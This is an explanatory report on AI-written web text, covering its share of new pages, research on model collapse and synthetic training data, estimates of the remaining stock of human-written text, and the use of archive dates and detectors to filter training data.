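**Search rankings.** AI-written articles are a minority in search results and also in chatbot answers, where people had written 82 percent of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, according to Axios. If poor search performance caused the plateau in new articles, as Graphite suggests, the flow share could rise again once search engines rank AI-written articles higher. Google does not aim to exclude them all, and a spokesperson told Axios that not all AI-created content is spam.

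The explanation also applies mainly to publishers who depend on strangers finding them. A restaurant may use a model to write its menu page for customers who already know its name, and a low search ranking would not discourage it much.

Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles protects a heavily used site, but large platforms can do little about the overall AI-written share of web text. Most of the growth has come from millions of small sites with few links, and these have no common owner who could impose a rule.

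**Labelling laws.** A law that requires publishers to label AI-written text could reduce the flow share if readers avoided labelled pages or search engines ranked them lower, but it would not itself remove any text. The effect would depend on how many small publishers complied. Few newspapers now disclose their use of AI, so voluntary labels have had little chance to change anything.

### When the measured share and the true share diverge

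AI-written text that detectors miss can make the share appear to level off while it is still rising. If the true share of new articles rose from 50 to 60 percent, Graphite's detectors would have to start missing about 18 percent of AI-written articles for its figure to stay near 50. They missed less than 2 percent in Graphite's own tests, so undetected text is unlikely to explain the whole plateau so far, unless many publishers rewrite AI drafts or use models that are harder to detect. Undetected text could become a bigger problem by 2030.

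A study's definition of AI-written text may also come to affect its result more than its choice of detector. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) predicts that most content will become a mixture of authentic and synthetic material, with the synthetic part eventually larger, though it gives no date. If most people let a model revise whatever they write, a study that counts any AI editing could find a flow share close to 100 percent in 2030, while a study of the same pages that counts only text drafted by a model might find 50 percent.

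## Does AI-written web text harm the models trained on it?

AI-written web text seems to do little damage to new models as long as they also train on plenty of human text. Models deteriorate badly when each trains only on the previous model's output. That result prompted most of the warnings about model collapse, but developers do not train models that way. Two milder harms are more plausible. Each additional page may improve a model less than it used to, and rare facts and turns of phrase may drop out of what models learn. The most direct test compared models trained on crawls from different years, but the crawls went only up to spring 2024, when about a tenth of English pages were AI-written.

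### The simplest case of model collapse

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has two parameters: the mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose someone measures the heights of *n* people, fits a bell curve to them, draws *n* new heights at random from that curve, and fits a second curve to the new heights alone. They then repeat the drawing and fitting many times, always drawing from the latest curve. Each later curve represents a language model trained only on the previous model's output.

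The variance tends to shrink, because a sample's values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. On average, each round multiplies the variance by (1 − 1/*n*), so after *k* rounds:

expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* × original variance

With *n* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 37 percent of the original. Very tall and very short people gradually disappear from the samples.

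Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they calculate a variance, which removes this bias. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. The average variance over many runs now stays constant, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In a typical run with *n* = 100, about 36 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Each round also shifts the mean by a random amount, and nothing corrects these shifts.

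Rare items disappear in a similar way. If a word makes up one in 1,000 tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the word, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

Larger samples slow this process. With a million heights in each round instead of 100, the expected variance falls by only 0.01 percent in 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters and shows that it can avoid collapse if the samples keep growing fast enough. If the sample of heights started at 100 and doubled every round, the expected variance would fall by about 2 percent in total, however many rounds followed. If the model has a systematic bias, the samples must grow even faster.

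### The experiment behind the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models. They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This cut its perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens.

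They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on these continuations. In one version of the experiment, later models never trained on the original articles. In the other, each round included a random 10 percent of them. The researchers ran each version five times.

Without the original articles, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. From a chart in an earlier version of the paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimated that the final perplexity was 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, which fits the first reading better. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

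The text samples look worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but they also produced some strings that it would almost never have generated. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity.

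The experiment differs from ordinary training in several ways. It used one small model and its direct descendants, while the web contains text from many models. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. This removes much of the variety before the next round of training. Most importantly, each new set of generated text replaced the previous one.

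### Keeping the old data

Releasing a new model does not erase the web's old pages, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the training data in each round with adding new data to everything collected before.

Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns from *T* real examples with random noise of variance σ². It then generates *T* new examples, with fresh noise, for the next model. Earlier work by Dohmatob and others had shown that if these examples replace the old ones, the expected error of the *n*th model is:

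error = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

The error therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the new examples join the old ones instead, the last factor changes:

error = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It stays small because the examples from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the data by then. Their noise therefore shifts the model only 1/*i* as far as it would if the model were trained on those examples alone, and squaring that fraction gives 1/*i*².

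Part of this benefit could come from having more data. To separate the two effects, the researchers also considered a third case, in which each model trains on a growing set that contains only its predecessor's output. These are the errors relative to the first model's:

| Model | Old data replaced | Replaced, but with a growing set | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
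| 100th | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

Training each new model on more data slows the deterioration, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on it. Even then, the error can end up 64 percent higher than the first model's.

Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, the error on the original stories rose for every model size. When the researchers added each model's stories to the earlier ones instead, the error stayed level or fell. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were AI-written too.

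The team also tested a model that generates the shapes of molecules. Over eight rounds, its error rose when new data replaced old and stayed about level when the data accumulated. In a model that generates faces, replacing the data eventually made all the faces look alike. When the data accumulated, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

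This set-up is harsher than reality because nobody adds new human data after the first round. It is also more favourable because each model trains on everything collected so far, whereas a developer may train on only a selection of a growing web. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error also seems to level off when models train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, though no one had proved this when they wrote. The regression result also depends on the models' errors being random, so that errors from different rounds partly cancel out. If AI-written text always differs from human text in the same way, adding more of it will not cancel the difference.

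### Can a small share of AI-written text limit the gains from scale?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this kind of systematic difference. Their models train once, on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. The two kinds have the same inputs, but slightly different rules connect the inputs to the answers. For large training sets, and in the simplest version of their model, the error on real data is approximately:

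error = σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *p* is the synthetic fraction and *c*² is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second term does not depend on *n*, so extra data cannot bring the error below it. The model learns a blend of the two rules that lies a fraction *p* of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one, and squaring that distance gives *p*²*c*².

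Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that a synthetic fraction as small as 1 percent is enough to stop larger training sets from helping. That is true in their model, but the floor at 1 percent is very low. If *d* is 100 and both σ² and *c*² are 1, the errors are:

| Training examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 24% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.059 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.058 |
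| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.058 |

With 1 percent synthetic data, the error stops falling at about a ten-thousandth. With 24 percent, the estimated AI-written share of crawlable pages in August 2026, it stops falling by 100,000 examples. The minimum error is proportional to the square of the synthetic fraction, so it is 576 times higher at 24 percent than at 1 percent.

These numbers do not apply directly to language models, because nobody knows what value of *c*² would describe the difference between AI-written and human text. The numbers also depend heavily on three of the assumptions.

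Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if they follow a different distribution from the test data. By this definition, human-written advertisements would be synthetic data for a model tested on encyclopedia articles. Web crawls have always contained a lot of such text, and models have kept improving as they were trained on larger crawls.

In the regression model, an example's inputs don't indicate which rule produced the answer, so the model has to compromise between the two rules. But a language model often has clues to the kind of text it is continuing, so it could in principle learn to continue a chatbot-like article in one way and an angry forum post in another, without blending them.

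**Training on a mixture.** Giving the synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if their weight falls to almost nothing. But *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that a two-stage training schedule avoids the floor in a similar model. A developer can easily use such a schedule for text it generated itself. For a web crawl, it would first have to identify the AI-written pages.

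Dohmatob and colleagues also tested their predictions on neural networks. With handwritten digits, extra data helped less as the synthetic share rose, and eventually stopped helping. They then trained small GPT-2 language models on mixtures of children's stories, some written by a larger model and some by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected a plateau but did not observe one. Larger models did better than smaller ones when trained on up to about 10 billion tokens of purely synthetic stories, but worse beyond about 30 billion.

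### Which claims really conflict?

Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern a model's error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, and a rise without limit. Four concern what the model produces: variance shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or material appears that has no counterpart in the real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly the error falls as the training set grows.

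Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same chart. Alemohammad and others trained a series of image generators on accumulating data, and the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it showed that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

The experiments described above fit together better if each definition gets its own answer:

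| Meaning of "collapse" | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes, in linear regression | No, in linear regression |
| Error rises at all | Yes, for stories, molecules and faces | Yes for faces, no for stories |
| More data stop helping | Yes, if synthetic data differ systematically | Yes, but with a lower floor |
| Rare features vanish | Yes | Some do, such as glasses in the faces |

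Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Dohmatob and colleagues, because an error can stay below a fixed limit even if extra data can't reduce it. The evidence still conflicts on how generally accumulating data helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Martínez and others, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, in which performance fell quickly even though the old data stayed in the training set.

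Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely, that models will lose some rare cases, and that the gains from extra data may change. They based this forecast on a weighting that favours studies with realistic conditions, and the choice of weights is a matter of judgement. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so their view is not independent of that paper.

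They also consider how long total collapse would take in a simple model where each round copies its text at random from the last. The expected number of rounds before every token is the same grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so with trillions of tokens it would take trillions of models. Rare items vanish much sooner. A phrase that appears once in the whole training set has about a 37 percent chance of being lost in the first round, whatever the size of the set.

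### Synthetic text that developers choose

AI developers also generate training text on purpose. They can choose the model, the subject and the instructions, and discard poor results. For mathematics and programming, they can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only solutions with the right answer or code that passes its tests. These checks add information that the model's output alone does not contain, so this differs from training a model on its own unchecked output.

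*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest controlled studies of synthetic pretraining text. The researchers trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl. A model with 7 billion parameters produced two kinds of synthetic text: crawled pages rephrased either in clear, encyclopedic English or as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from scratch on subjects drawn from the crawl. The researchers measured how well each trained model predicted human text from 15 sources, including Wikipedia.

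| Training text | Result compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No better |
| One third rephrased pages | Same error 5 to 10 times faster with large training sets |
| Two thirds rephrased pages | Similar to one third |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |

Rephrased text helped when the researchers mixed it with ordinary pages, and the best proportion of rephrased text settled at about 30 percent. High proportions worked slightly less well for larger models. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text.

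These results count against the simplest reading of strong model collapse, that any text unlike the test data makes a model worse. Common Crawl's word frequencies were closer to those of the test texts than any other training set's, yet the mixtures with rephrased pages produced better models. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on collapse mixed, because the rephrased pages did not make models worse, but training on the textbooks produced patterns that the theory predicts.

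The crawl in this study was unfiltered, and rephrasing a messy page also cleans it, so developers who already filter their pages carefully would probably gain less from rephrasing. The study covers only one round of training on synthetic text, and its conclusions about the largest models and training sets are extrapolations.

Such gains could also arise because the rewriting model has memorised test questions and put them into the training text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked for this by looking for ten-word sequences that also occur in common tests. It found them in 735 documents per billion tokens of rephrased text, compared with 841 in the original pages, so rephrasing did not increase the overlap.

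Unlabelled AI-written pages in a crawl are different because their owners chose the subjects to attract customers or advertising and may not have checked the facts. A page that a person drafted and a model polished is similar to the rephrased text in the Meta study, because the information came from a person. A page generated from a one-line request is more like the textbooks, because the model had to supply the content. About a third of English-only pages with a paragraph or more of text may now be AI-written. A similar proportion of textbooks still improved on the crawl, while two thirds made the models worse. The comparison is rough, since a plumber's web page is much less informative than a textbook chapter.

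### Models trained on old and new crawls

The most direct way to look for harm is to train identical models on equal amounts of text from crawls of different years. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 paper on building an open training corpus from 96 crawls, includes such an experiment. For each crawl, the researchers applied the same basic filters, removed duplicates, and trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens. They tested all 192 models on a standard set of benchmarks.

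Models trained on some crawls performed much better than models trained on others, and the last few crawls were among the good ones. The researchers looked at which sites were most common in each crawl and whether test questions had leaked into the text, but found no conclusive explanation for the differences.

The Hugging Face researchers then asked whether AI-written text had improved the recent crawls. As a rough measure of how much the crawls contained, they counted expressions that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these expressions was steady until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Because models trained on the newest crawls still performed well, the researchers concluded that AI-written text "does not seem to drastically harm" models and might even help. They added that this may not hold for much larger training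 runs.

The experiment is good evidence against a sudden, severe harm, but it has three limits. The first is that its crawls end in spring 2024. At the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated, about 7 percent of all pages and about a tenth of English-only pages were AI-written by then. The English-only share has since roughly tripled. If the formula for strong model collapse applied, the floor on the error would now be about ten times higher.

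The second limit is the size of the training runs. They used 27 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the 15 trillion in the full FineWeb corpus. A floor on the error matters most when more data would barely improve the model, so runs this small may not show its full effect. Benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning may also miss the loss of rare facts or unusual styles.

Finally, crawls from different years differ in many ways that have nothing to do with AI. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a manual check of documents in 22 languages, which found unnatural-looking text about half as often in Common Crawl's captures from 2017 to 2020 as in those from 2012 to 2014. Both sets came before ChatGPT, so a newer crawl can be better because the crawler or the choice of pages improved. Such an improvement could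 hide moderate harm from AI-written text.

A comparison of old and new crawls could favour either, depending on how researchers remove duplicates. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), text from a late 2013 crawl was of much lower quality when the team removed duplicates across all crawls instead of within that crawl alone.

### Is the web losing variety?

If AI-written pages resemble one another more than human-written pages do, a crawl of the same size will contain fewer distinct ideas. Dolezal and colleagues tested this on their monthly samples of new English pages. They used a small neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared pairs of pages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for texts on unrelated subjects.

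The average similarity between AI-written pages was 0.0701, 33 percent higher than the 0.0526 between human-written ones. Pages also tended to be more alike in months with a higher AI-written share. The correlation was 0.47, so the AI-written share accounts for about 22 percent of the variation between months. A correlation this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance if the months were independent (p = 0.004).

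However, the months are not really independent. The AI-written share rose throughout the period, so anything else that changed steadily from 2022 to 2025 would also correlate with it. Satharasi and Iyengar found that texts online were already becoming more similar before ChatGPT.

The direct comparison between AI-written and human-written pages avoids that problem but doesn't control for subject. AI-written text is concentrated on commercial sites, and two pages about plumbing will be more alike than a page about plumbing and a diary, whoever wrote them. Comparing pages on the same subject would show how much of the difference comes from the writing. Both average similarity scores are also close to zero, so most pairs of pages still have little in common.

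Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the AI-written share and three other possible signs of decline: factual errors, similarity of style and repetitive text. The result for errors does not necessarily contradict the newspaper study mentioned earlier, which found false claims far more often in AI-written articles. That study compared individual articles, while Dolezal and colleagues looked for a trend across whole monthly samples, in which most pages were still written by humans.

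The researchers did not train any models, so their results show only that the available text may be getting narrower. Developers can also narrow it themselves through filtering. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the pages of the FineWeb corpus that a classifier rated as educational, and the classifier learned from a language model's ratings. Training on this selection raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on a broad knowledge test and from 46 to 57 percent on a test of science questions. The filtering also discarded 92 percent of the text and shifted the balance of subjects towards education and history, and away from business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on such a corpus could have a narrower range than one trained on the whole crawl, even if people had written every page.

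## How scarce will verified human-written text become?

Human-written text from before ChatGPT will stay available because archives keep copies of it, but nobody can add to it. By 2025, the largest training sets with published sizes were about as big as all the usable pre-ChatGPT text in Common Crawl. People still write new text, but it is mixed with AI-written text that filters only partly remove. New text with good evidence of a human author is the scarcest kind. Developers can pay for small amounts of it, but not for the trillions of tokens that pretraining needs.

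### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock

The best-known estimate of how much human text exists comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the "effective stock" of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock includes only text good enough to train on, and it counts the same text several times if a model can usefully be trained on it more than once.

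The calculation starts with Google's index, which the researchers estimate at 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain. The index alone could hold from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. Villalobos and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew each input at random from its plausible range, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens.

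They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text without hurting the model, and training on the same text repeatedly could have the effect of three to five times as much text. If 20 percent is usable and repetition triples the effective amount, the result is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or 306 trillion tokens. The headline figure therefore represents only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

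On the demand side, the largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth gives 332 trillion in 2028. The researchers combined this trend with a projection from computing power. A common rule for getting the best model from *C* arithmetic operations is to train on this many tokens:

tokens = √(20*C*/6)

They expected the largest training run of 2028 to use 5 × 10²⁸ operations, for which the rule gives about 410 trillion tokens. The combined forecast for "full use", the point at which a single training run would use the entire stock, has a median of 2028 and an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032.

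That date depends on how developers train their models. Many train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Training on five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same computing power, which moves the date of full use to 2027. Training on 100 times the recommended number requires ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025.

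The same team's earlier forecast, made in 2022, was too pessimistic. It predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, assuming that about half of it had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

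### Training sets since the forecast

Training sets have grown about as fast as Epoch AI projected, at least where companies publish their sizes. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A year later, it reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, and the Chinese company Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, 2.4 times the Llama 3 total. But the newer totals are not all human text, since Meta's includes images and video and Alibaba's includes synthetic text. On the same trend, the largest sets would have reached about 86 trillion tokens in spring 2026. That figure is hard to check because the American companies with the strongest models do not publish their totals.

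Some prominent people said the limit had already arrived. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world had reached "peak data", but disputes this account. By Epoch AI's central estimate, Musk spoke too soon, since 36 trillion tokens is about a third of the distinct usable text. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, he was roughly right. Data Stewards describes a similar warning in the AI Index, an annual report on the field, that text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Those are Epoch AI's dates, so the warning probably repeats its forecast and isn't independent support for it.

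If a shortage of text were holding back pretraining, improvements in how well new models predict text should be slowing. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining alone. Lower values mean better predictions. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. The evaluation organisation METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The annual fall in perplexity itself rose from about 2 percent to 14 percent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls.

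So by late 2026, a lack of data had not stopped pretraining from improving. The curves do not show how much text the models trained on, how much of it people wrote or how many times the training repeated it. OpenAI's test text is code, and developers can generate and check synthetic code more easily than synthetic prose. Predictions of code could therefore keep improving while predictions of ordinary writing stalled.

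The causes of the acceleration are also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2025, that flat stretch would have looked the same as a data shortage. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same scores plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better data and methods.

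### Getting more from the same text

Rereading is the simplest way to stretch a fixed supply. Villalobos and colleagues rely on experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others, who trained models on the same text many times and fitted a formula to the results. If a model reads *U* distinct tokens once and then repeats them *R* more times, the training is worth about as much as this many fresh tokens:

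effective tokens = *U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))]

| Total passes | Worth, in fresh copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |

Four passes over the same text are almost as good as four times as much text, but by the fortieth pass the model is learning very little. Each pass takes the same amount of computing power, so few developers would train for that many passes. Epoch AI's cap of five corresponds to about six passes.

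The need to repeat data also limits how selective a developer can be. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that a developer who keeps only the best pages may need dozens of passes over them to fill a large training run, which gives worse results than using a larger, less polished collection. A strict filter for human authorship creates the same problem, since every page it discards means more repetition of the rest.

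Patel and Han also measured the gains from better text selection. They trained small models with each combination of the public methods and the public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, so part of the gain from newer text came from gathering more of the web, which developers cannot do again. The researchers expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb weaker text.

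A developer can also use more computing power per token by training a larger model on the same text. In a simplified calculation with 300 trillion tokens, the Villalobos team found that this could bring gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. The larger models would be more expensive to run.

Better algorithms reduce the text needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If developers split that saving evenly between smaller models and less text, the text needed would fall by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would offset roughly half of the historical growth in training sets. Together with synthetic text, better algorithms make a sudden stop in 2028 unlikely, and Villalobos and colleagues also expect developers to get past the limit.

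### How much of the text predates ChatGPT

Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus, which has 15 trillion tokens of filtered English text from 96 crawls, gives a starting point for estimating how much web text predates ChatGPT. Common Crawl made all but eight of the crawls before ChatGPT's release. If the crawls contributed equally, about 14 trillion tokens come from the earlier ones. But many pages appear in several crawls, and when the Hugging Face team removed duplicates across crawls, only about 4 trillion tokens remained.

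For all languages, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl held 130 trillion tokens in 2024, from over 250 billion pages. The eight later crawls account for about a tenth of those pages, assuming they were of average size. Applying the usable fraction of 10 to 40 percent to the rest gives the last row of this table:

| Text in Common Crawl from before ChatGPT | Usable tokens |
|---|---|
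| English, duplicates removed across crawls | About 4 trillion |
| English, duplicates removed within each crawl | About 14 trillion |
| All languages | 12–47 trillion |

Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is within the estimated range of 12 to 47 trillion for web text from before ChatGPT. Even if training on that text repeatedly made it as useful as five times as much text, or 60 to 235 trillion tokens, training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would outgrow it between late 2025 and mid-2027. Books, newspapers and journals would add to the total, but web text from before ChatGPT is already too small to be the only source for the largest training runs.

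The live copies are also disappearing. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that between 2 and 16 percent of links stop working each year. At those rates, between 15 and 75 percent of the pages online in November 2022 will be gone by November 2030. The Pew figure mentioned earlier, nearly 40 percent of 2013 pages gone after a decade, implies a loss of about 5 percent a year, or roughly a third of the 2022 pages by 2030. Pages that no archive saved are lost for training, so a new collector cannot reconstruct the 2022 web by crawling it now.

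Some kinds of new human writing are also declining. On Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. By the end of 2025, users were asking a few thousand questions a month, down from around 200,000 at the site's peak. Activity was already falling before ChatGPT, so chatbots don't explain all of the decline.

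People are still writing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, mostly on social platforms and in messaging apps. But a programmer who once posted a question in public may now ask a chatbot instead. Then only the chatbot's owner has a copy of the question, and other programmers don't write public answers to it.

### What a date proves

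A saved copy with a reliable date is the strongest easily obtained evidence that a human wrote a text. This method works for billions of pages, requires no judgement about style and does not become less reliable as language models improve. Strictly, the copy proves only that the text existed on that date.

An archive date applies only to the text saved on that date, even if the page's address stays the same. Suppose an archive first saved a page in 2018, and the owner had a model rewrite it in 2025. A developer who downloads the page today because its address has a 2018 record will get the rewritten text. Training on the archived 2018 copy avoids this problem.

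Someone could in principle tamper with the archived copy too. Archives can guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Common Crawl records a hash for each page it saves. If other people kept the 2018 list of hashes, anyone can check whether today's file has changed since then.

A date printed on a page is much weaker evidence, and most pages have none in their code. Some site owners update the date to make an article look current, and moving a site to new software can give every article the date of the move. A developer who relies on printed dates will therefore throw away some old human writing because it looks new. It is worse to mistake AI text for old human writing, which can happen when a site publishes an AI-written article today and dates it 2019. The age of a domain doesn't help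 either, since a new owner can fill an old site with generated articles.

### Machine-written text from before ChatGPT

Even a perfectly accurate date does not guarantee that a person wrote the text. Older, simpler programs had been filling parts of the web for years, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 had added a small amount of text.

Machine translation is probably the largest source. It is also the basis of a widely repeated claim that 57 percent of internet text is AI-generated. The number comes from a 2024 paper by Brian Thompson and colleagues, who studied a collection of sentences that other researchers had matched with their translations on the web. About 57 percent of the sentences in the collection existed in three or more languages. These tended to be poorer translations, which suggested that machines had produced many of them.

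The 57 percent is a share of sentences with known translations, not of all text online. The collection left out sentences without a match, which are most of what people write. The crawls it came from also predate ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure chatbot output. The paper still raises a real concern about old archives in languages with little original text online, where much of the text may be machine translation.

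The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, also consists mostly of articles written by a single program, whose output made it one of the largest editions. A developer who downloaded the whole edition for more Cebuano text would mostly get one template with different place names.

Spun text is another kind, made by software that replaces words with synonyms so that a copied article looks original to search engines or plagiarism checkers. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues found such text in scientific journals, including "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence".

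Detectors are a poor guide to how much old web text came from translation systems or article spinners. Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the old pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled, but it was trained to recognise text from language models, not from these earlier tools. An old archive is therefore nearly free of chatbot text, but some of it may still be machine-written, especially in smaller languages.

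### Filtering new text with a detector

For text written since ChatGPT, a developer can run a detector and keep whatever it does not flag. If *p* is the AI-written share before filtering, the human-written share of the pages kept is:

human share = (1 − *p*)(1 − FPR) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − FPR) + *p*(1 − sensitivity)]

In the earlier example, filtering with open Pangram, at its English error rates (a sensitivity of 0.725 and a false-positive rate, or FPR, of 4.5 percent), turned a crawl that was 24 percent AI-written into a set that was 92 percent human-written. If the AI-written share of the crawl rises to 60 percent, the same filter yields a set that is only 70 percent human-written. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second crawl has more AI-written pages for it to miss and fewer human-written pages to keep.

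A second detector helps less than one might hope, because detectors tend to miss the same texts. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI-generated texts that open Pangram had also missed. If that rate held on the web, a developer could run Pangram 4 on every page that open Pangram passed, and get these results:

| AI-written before filtering | Human share with open Pangram | Human share with both |
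|---|---|---|
| 24% | 92% | 97% |
| 40% | 84% | 94% |
| 60% | 70% | 87% |

The table leaves out Pangram 4's false positives, which are very rare. It may still be too optimistic, since the benchmark texts came mostly from models of around 2023. If open Pangram's sensitivity were half as high on text from newer models, filtering a crawl that was 60 percent AI-written would leave a set that was only 50 percent human-written.

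The sensitivity a developer needs also rises with the AI-written share. To get a set that is 99 percent human, a detector with the same false-positive rate would have to catch about 97 percent of AI-written pages when they make up 24 percent of the crawl, and 99.4 percent when they make up 60 percent. Without higher sensitivity, eliminating false positives would only raise the human share of the set from 70 to 71 percent in the 60 percent case. The false-positive rate does determine how much human writing the developer throws away.

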